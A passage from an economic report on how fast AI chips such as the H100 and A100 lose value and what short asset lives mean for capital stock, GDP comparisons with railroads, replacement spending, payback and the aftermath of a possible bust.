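Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, reached a much shorter economic life by applying a stricter test. Each year, the chip's rent had to cover its running costs, a fifth of its purchase price, and an 8% return on its book value at the start of the year. He assumed customers would rent the chip 60% of the time, or 5,256 hours a year. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports that, under this test, the H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year and lost over $4,400 in its fourth. Brightman concluded that its economic life is closer to three years than five.

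The fourth-year loss depends heavily on the rent. Each extra dollar an hour adds $5,256 a year, so another 84 cents an hour would have erased the loss. If Brightman used his early-2026 figure of just under $1, the break-even rent is a little over $1.80. The October 2025 contract low was slightly below that, but every later price in the table except his own spot figure is above it. The fourth year would make a profit of roughly $2,700 at the March contract rate of $2.35, and about $4,800 at September's $2.75.

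His choice of depreciation schedule also affects the size of the loss. The loss was 34% of the chip's book value at the start of year four, when 40% of its cost remained. These figures imply a purchase price of about $32,500. A five-year front-loaded schedule would have cut the fourth-year loss to about $1,700 at the same rent.

A loss on this test would not be a reason to switch the chip off. The owner has already paid for it, and Brightman accepts that it stays in service because it still covers its running costs. On his figures, the second year's profit alone exceeded the purchase price. That profit looks too high, since it requires rent of more than $8 an hour for a full year, but even on Zeoli's lower rents the chip had paid for itself before the end of year two. Brightman's test is more useful for deciding whether to buy a chip now, because a buyer cannot count on 2023 rents.

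### Four values for one chip

Some of the disagreement comes from people valuing chips in different ways. Rajgopal distinguishes what a chip cost, what it earns in use, what it would sell for, and what the same computing power would cost to buy today. For an A100, these come out far apart:

- **Cost:** $12,000 at launch for the 40 GB model.
- **Earnings in use:** about $3,800 to $7,200 a year after running costs, at Zeoli's rents and 70% utilization.
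- **Sale price:** about $1,900 in March 2026 for the 40 GB model. Cao and colleagues also list an A100 at $5,800, probably the 80 GB model.
- **Cost of equal computing power:** between about $1,600 and $8,000, depending on what "equal" means.

The last range follows from trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured. The speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI has doubled every 1.43 years, while their prices have doubled about every five years. The cost of a given amount of arithmetic has therefore fallen by about 29% a year. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, has doubled only about every 3.3 years, and its cost has fallen by about 7% a year. Running a language model for users often depends more on bandwidth than on arithmetic, so an old chip can be much less outdated for that job than for work limited by arithmetic.

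A company doesn't necessarily have to write down an A100 that is earning well just because its resale price is low. Under US accounting rules, a company writes down equipment only if the total cash it expects from using and then selling the equipment is less than the equipment's book value. The test usually covers a group of assets.

Rajgopal estimated the makeup of Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data, partly because Meta does not rent computing power to outsiders. Meta's chips rank advertisements and posts, and outsiders cannot see how much each chip earns, so market rents are only an indirect check on the useful lives Meta has chosen. As Rajgopal argues, old chips that still work don't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment paid off.

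### Whether a shortage is holding up rents

The main reason to distrust the recent rents is that buyers cannot get enough new chips. Duprey reported that Nvidia's finance chief said in August 2026 that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" and that supply would remain a constraint at least until the end of its 2028 fiscal year. HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026) cites Silicon Data for another sign of scarcity, that B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, were reselling at 158% of their original price, which long life cannot explain.

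New supply could bring rents down quickly. The H100's rent fell by more than half between the summer of 2023 and early 2025, though the chip itself did not change. Duprey notes that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, could ease the current shortage and weaken demand for older chips.

The A100 gives an idea of how far rents might fall. If its rent had dropped by 29% a year since 2020, in line with the cost of arithmetic, it would now be about 51 cents an hour, barely above the running cost. At 7% a year, in line with the cost of bandwidth, it would be about $2.70. The actual rent, $1.02 to $1.58, is between the two, so a shortage isn't needed to explain it. But the rent could still fall a lot if new chips become easy to get. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will keep older GPUs useful. That demand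 could outlast the shortage, though Ornn sells GPU price data and has an interest in an active rental market.

Part of an old chip's rent may be payment for the powered building around it. A card earns nothing until someone installs it in a server with power, cooling and a network connection. This may explain why prices of $1,900, or even $5,800, look so low for a card that can earn $3,800 or more a year. Cape Fear Advisors argues that this powered space is the scarce asset, and that owners rarely remove a working rack to sell its chips. When a rental contract ends, the owner will accept any rent above the cost of keeping the rack on. If supply caught up with demand, old chips could therefore keep running for years while earning very little.

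A power shortage can lengthen or shorten the working life of old chips, depending on whether new chips are also scarce. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes the A100's continued profitability to power constraints and older buildings. Brightman expects limited power to lead owners to replace old chips with more efficient ones, but they can do so only when newer chips are available and the building can house them. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch.

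## What short asset lives mean for GDP comparisons and for sustaining the spending

Even if an AI chip generates revenue for six years, its owner will have to replace it several times over the life of a railroad track. Spending a given share of GDP on chips therefore supports a smaller stock of capital than spending it on track, and more of each year's spending goes to replacement.

### How much capital a share of GDP can sustain

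Wachter and Wachter track the capital stock, the value of all the capital in place at one time, with a standard equation:

next year's stock = (1 − δ)K + I

K is this year's stock, I is this year's capital spending, and δ is the annual depreciation rate. If GDP (Y) grows at a rate g, the stock keeps a constant share of GDP only if it also grows at g. Next year's stock must then equal (1 + g)K, so I = (g + δ)K. Dividing by GDP gives:

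I/Y = (g + δ) × K/Y

Suppose GDP grows by 3% a year and companies spend 2.4% of it on AI every year. If the annual depreciation rate (δ) is 25%, that spending sustains a stock worth 8.6% of GDP (2.4 divided by 0.28, the sum of the depreciation and growth rates). If δ is 3%, the same spending sustains a stock worth 40% of GDP.

A rate of 25% is reasonable for chips. The resale prices in the previous section imply that the A100 lost roughly 26% of its value a year and the H100 about 24%. Older computers lost value at a similar pace. BEA's *Depreciation Schedules for Autos, Computers, and Computer Peripherals* reports that mainframes installed between 1980 and 1994 kept 30% of their value after four years, close to the 32% that a constant 25% rate would leave. A rate of 3% is slightly above BEA's figures for track, but it may still be too low. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) notes that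 newer Canadian studies found faster depreciation than the US agencies assume, especially for structures.

Depreciation rates differ less between whole AI and railroad projects than between chips and track. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) attributes about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus to computing equipment, as does Kedrosky. Wachter and Wachter use this split to calculate an alternative rate of 15%, assuming 5% for the buildings and 20% for the equipment. The rough estimate earlier in this report for a whole nineteenth-century railroad was just under 4%. The table assumes spending of 2.4% of GDP a year, starting from nothing.

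| Asset | δ | Stock after five years (% of GDP) | Stock eventually sustained (% of GDP) | Eventual share of spending that is replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 25% | 6.8 | 8.6 | 89% |
| Whole AI campus | 15% | 8.2 | 13.3 | 83% |
| Whole railroad | 4% | 10.2 | 34.3 | 57% |
| Long-lived structures | 3% | 10.4 | 40.0 | 50% |

Asset lifetimes make a fairly small difference in the first years of a boom. After five years, the campus stock is about four-fifths the size of the railroad stock, because little of either has worn out. The gap widens later, when most data center spending replaces old assets while the railroad is still growing. Since the AI boom began only in 2024, spending as a share of GDP is still a fair guide to how fast its capital is building up, but it will become less reliable if the spending continues for decades.

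### Gross and net investment

GDP includes gross investment, which is all capital spending, whether it adds to the capital stock or replaces worn-out assets. For example, BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* counts major structural replacements to buildings along with new construction. Net domestic product subtracts depreciation. Once the stocks in the table are constant relative to GDP, gross investment is 2.4% of GDP each for chips and long-lived structures, but net investment is 0.3% for chips and 1.2% for structures.

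Low net investment doesn't make the spending wasteful, because the chips produce computing services while they last, and the services that customers buy for final use also count toward GDP. But a country that spends 2.4% of GDP on chips every year ends up with much less capital than one that spends the same on railroad track.

AI spending also adds less to GDP when the equipment is imported. Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI investment accounted for about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The contribution would have been larger if net imports of computers and parts had not subtracted 0.45 points.

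Wachter and Wachter show that an industry's share of investment can be much larger than its share of the capital stock. They assume that the hyperscalers' $155 billion of capex in 2022 only replaced what had worn out. At a depreciation rate of 25%, this implies a capital stock of $620 billion. For the rest of the economy they use a rate of 7%, which implies a stock of about $65 trillion. The hyperscalers thus accounted for 3.3% of private investment but only 0.9% of the capital stock. The 0.9% depends on the assumed rates, not a count of assets, and would be about 1.6% if the hyperscalers' rate were 15%.

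Brightman applied the distinction to an estimate of $650 billion for the 2026 capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. He found that this spending would add only about $215 billion to their capital if the hardware had a three-year economic life, or $125 billion if it had a two-year life. He describes the rest as replacement of obsolete hardware.

That description is misleading. His result fits a calculation that subtracts a third of the capex from each of the last three years, including 2026. About half of the $435 billion he subtracts is therefore value that equipment bought in 2026 loses in its first year. Equipment reaching the end of a three-year life in 2026 would date from 2023, when the four companies' capex was $175 billion.

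He also seems to apply the three-year life to buildings. If only two-thirds of capex goes to equipment that lasts three years, and purchases lose an average of half a year's depreciation in the year they arrive, net investment in 2026 is roughly $400 billion, or about 60% of the total. But this depends on capex growing. If capex stayed at $650 billion, equipment depreciation would equal equipment purchases in about three years, and after that only the buildings and power systems would add to the capital stock.

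### Whether companies must keep repeating the peak

Brightman argues that if hardware lasts three years, companies must replace about a third of it every year to maintain capacity, which makes much of their capital spending unavoidable maintenance. The estimate for capital spending in 2027 is 3.4% of GDP, well above the railroads' average over two decades of heavy building. On this view, AI companies would have to keep spending at a rate that railroads reached only briefly in order to preserve what they had built.

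The equation gives a lower figure. Starting from $620 billion in 2022, adding each year's capex and subtracting 25% of the stock gives about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2027, or 6.7% of GDP. Keeping the stock at that share of GDP would take about $605 billion a year, or 1.9% of GDP. At a depreciation rate of 15%, it would take 1.5% of GDP. Companies would have to spend at least as large a share of GDP every year as telecom companies did at the height of their boom, though they could spend less than at the 2027 peak.

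Small differences in chip life have a large effect on replacement spending. Replacing every $1 trillion of installed chips costs $250 billion a year if they last four years and $167 billion if they last six. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs analysis, projects $7.6 trillion of AI capex from 2026 to 2031 and calls chip life the most influential variable in that total.

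Wachter and Wachter also use the equation to estimate how much AI productivity must rise for the spending to break even. In their model, companies respond to a single jump in productivity by enlarging their capital stock in the same proportion, then replace a quarter of it each year. The $2,452 billion of capex from 2024 to 2027 breaks even if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. About $1,050 billion of this enlarges the stock, and the other $1,400 billion covers depreciation. If the depreciation rate is 15% instead of 25%, the required factor falls to 2.2, mainly because the same 2022 spending then implies a larger starting stock.

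What companies must spend afterward depends on whether further jumps of the same size follow in 2029 and 2030:

| Further jumps | Replacement spending per year ($ billion) | AI sector's share of output | GDP added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 441 | 8% | 5% |
| One | 1,186 | 19% | 20% |
| Two | 3,192 | 39% | 58% |

If there is no further jump, spending can fall by 60% from its 2027 level without shrinking the stock. The much larger sums in the other rows would come with a much larger AI sector that could pay for them. Wachter and Wachter assume that companies will at least break even and work out what those companies must believe, so their model does not test whether the spending is wise. They acknowledge that managers may be too optimistic, or that each company may be investing as if it will win a market that they cannot all win.

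### Whether chips pay for their own replacement

Replacing chips is easier to afford if they earn back their cost quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates a payback period of about one year. The estimate is for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs, which costs $3 million, or $4.5 million with its share of the land, building, power and cooling. At October 2025 list prices, renting the rack for a year cost between $6.6 million at CoreWeave and $10.1 million at Oracle. Running it cost about $190,000 a year, more than half of which was for electricity.

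Taken literally, these figures imply a payback of five to eight months. The economists allow for a longer period because they lack data on idle time, discounts on long contracts, failures, and the cost of management software. For example, if customers rent CoreWeave's rack 70% of the time and pay half the list price, the rack earns $2.1 million a year after running costs and takes just over two years to pay back.

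Cloud revenue also suggests a payback period longer than one year. Carpinelli and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about $350 billion in cloud revenue over four quarters, with growth well above 20%. At 25% growth, that would be about $70 billion more than the year before. The three companies' capex in 2024 was $180 billion. The comparison is loose because some of that money went to warehouses, replacements and computing for their own products, but a one-year payback across all their capex would have increased revenue by much more.

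Even a two-year payback would leave plenty of cash for replacement. If a chip's earnings are steady, the share needed to replace it equals its payback period divided by its life. For a chip that lasts five years, that share is 20% with a one-year payback, 40% with a two-year payback and 80% with a four-year payback. Rents usually fall as a chip ages, which raises these shares. Customers may also be unable to keep paying these rents. Brightman pointed out in April 2026 that AI users were paying less than the full cost of their computing, while leading AI developers expected to lose billions of dollars.

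Carpinelli and colleagues think quick payback largely answers worries about returns on investment, but they concede that it doesn't answer worries about free cash flow, the cash a company has left after its capital spending. If demand for computing rises permanently, replacement spending must rise permanently too, so shareholders would receive much less over time than the first year's rents suggest.

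### Cheaper chips and the option to stop buying

A company can replace an old chip's computing power for less than it originally paid. On the price trends in the previous section, the cost of arithmetic falls by 29% a year and the cost of memory bandwidth by 7%. After five years, matching the arithmetic performance of a $300,000 server would cost about $54,000, and matching its memory bandwidth would cost about $209,000. The equation above measures the stock by its value, so it overstates what a company must spend to keep its computing power constant.

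But few AI companies want to keep their computing power constant. Brightman gives the example of a 50-megawatt data center that cannot get more electricity. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, replacing every chip doubles the data center's output, and a competitor that keeps its old chips falls behind. He thinks each company may be right to upgrade even if the competition ruins returns for all of them, as it did for telecom companies in the late 1990s. Lee and Greenbaum assume in their baseline that customers respond to cheaper computing by using more of it rather than spending less.

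Companies can also stop replacing chips when they no longer want the capacity. This makes short lives an advantage for a company that has overbuilt, because it can retire a fifth or more of its chips each year without buying new ones, while a railroad with too much track is left with it for decades.

Commitments to buildings are harder to get out of. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's estimate that hyperscalers have about $970 billion in lease commitments, $660 billion of it off their balance sheets. Microsoft's commitments for leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers, rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. Even leases with exit options can be expensive to leave. Meta can leave its $30 billion Hyperion data center every four years after its lease begins in 2029, but it must then make up the difference if the property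 sells for less than a guaranteed minimum.

Debt makes a slowdown harder to withstand. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, writes that bonds financed more than three-quarters of the railroad boom, which left railroads unable to meet their debts when revenue fell. Hyperscalers have paid for much of their AI capital spending from profits, but Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed from 2025 to 2028. For now, outside investors mostly lend against buildings and power systems, while the hyperscalers pay for much of the computing equipment.

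### What a bust would leave behind

After the panic of 1873, a third of American railroad bonds stopped paying interest within two years, and construction of new lines nearly ended. Ahamed estimates that the crisis delayed the network's growth by about five years, but building then resumed. Track mileage grew from 9,000 in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and did not peak until 1916, at 254,000. By 2020, railroads had abandoned 63% of the peak mileage, leaving about 93,000 miles. This decline came decades after the boom, and Wachter and Wachter attribute it to competition from cars and highways.

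Other busts also left long-lived assets. Kshirsagar notes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that power plants and transmission lines from the 1920s and 1930s lasted 40 to 50 years, although Samuel Insull's utility empire collapsed in 1932. Much of the fiber that telecom companies laid in the 1990s is still in use, although many of those companies went bankrupt. Investors lost money in each case, but farms, factories and internet companies kept benefiting from the infrastructure.

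Kshirsagar expects AI to leave much less behind. He gives chips a life of one to three years and predicts that in a 2027 bust, two-year-old H100s would be comparatively worthless. The rental prices and failure records in the previous section contradict that estimate. A bust would lower rental prices, but buyers could keep running the old chips. That could give universities and start-ups a few years of cheap computing, though not the decades of use that buyers of bankrupt railroads got.

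The buildings and power connections would last longer than the computing equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. If the owner replaces nothing, the equipment loses 25% of its value a year and the rest loses 5%, the campus would be worth 41% of its original cost after five years and 23% after ten. Most of the remaining value would be in the building and power supply. A railroad losing 4% of its value a year would keep 66% after ten years.

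Even the building may become outdated faster than that. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a rack of older servers drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a modern AI rack can draw 80 to 120 and often needs liquid cooling. Lee and Greenbaum report that some data centers designed less than two years ago may be inadequate for the next generation of chips. The grid connection is a safer asset because it can serve later equipment, and a new one takes five to seven years to obtain in many regions. Models could also remain useful longer than the chips that trained them. Kshirsagar suggests that open-weight models might serve the same role as the track and fiber left over from earlier busts.

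Wachter and Wachter reply that the investment should be judged by whether the gain in productivity justified it at the time, not by the amount of stranded hardware. At a depreciation rate of 25%, companies will replace most of today's chips within about four years whether or not there is a bust. A chip that has already earned back its cost with a good return was a worthwhile investment even if it leaves nothing of lasting value.

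That is right for a chip's owner, but it sets a harder test for AI than for railroads. A railroad that bankrupted its builders could still justify its cost to society over the next 40 years, as farms and towns grew around it. Businesses often take a long time to reorganize around a new technology. Electrification, for example, took about 40 years to spread from the power sector to the rest of the economy. If AI follows a similar course, today's chips will be gone before most of the gains arrive, and someone will have to pay for several more generations of them first.
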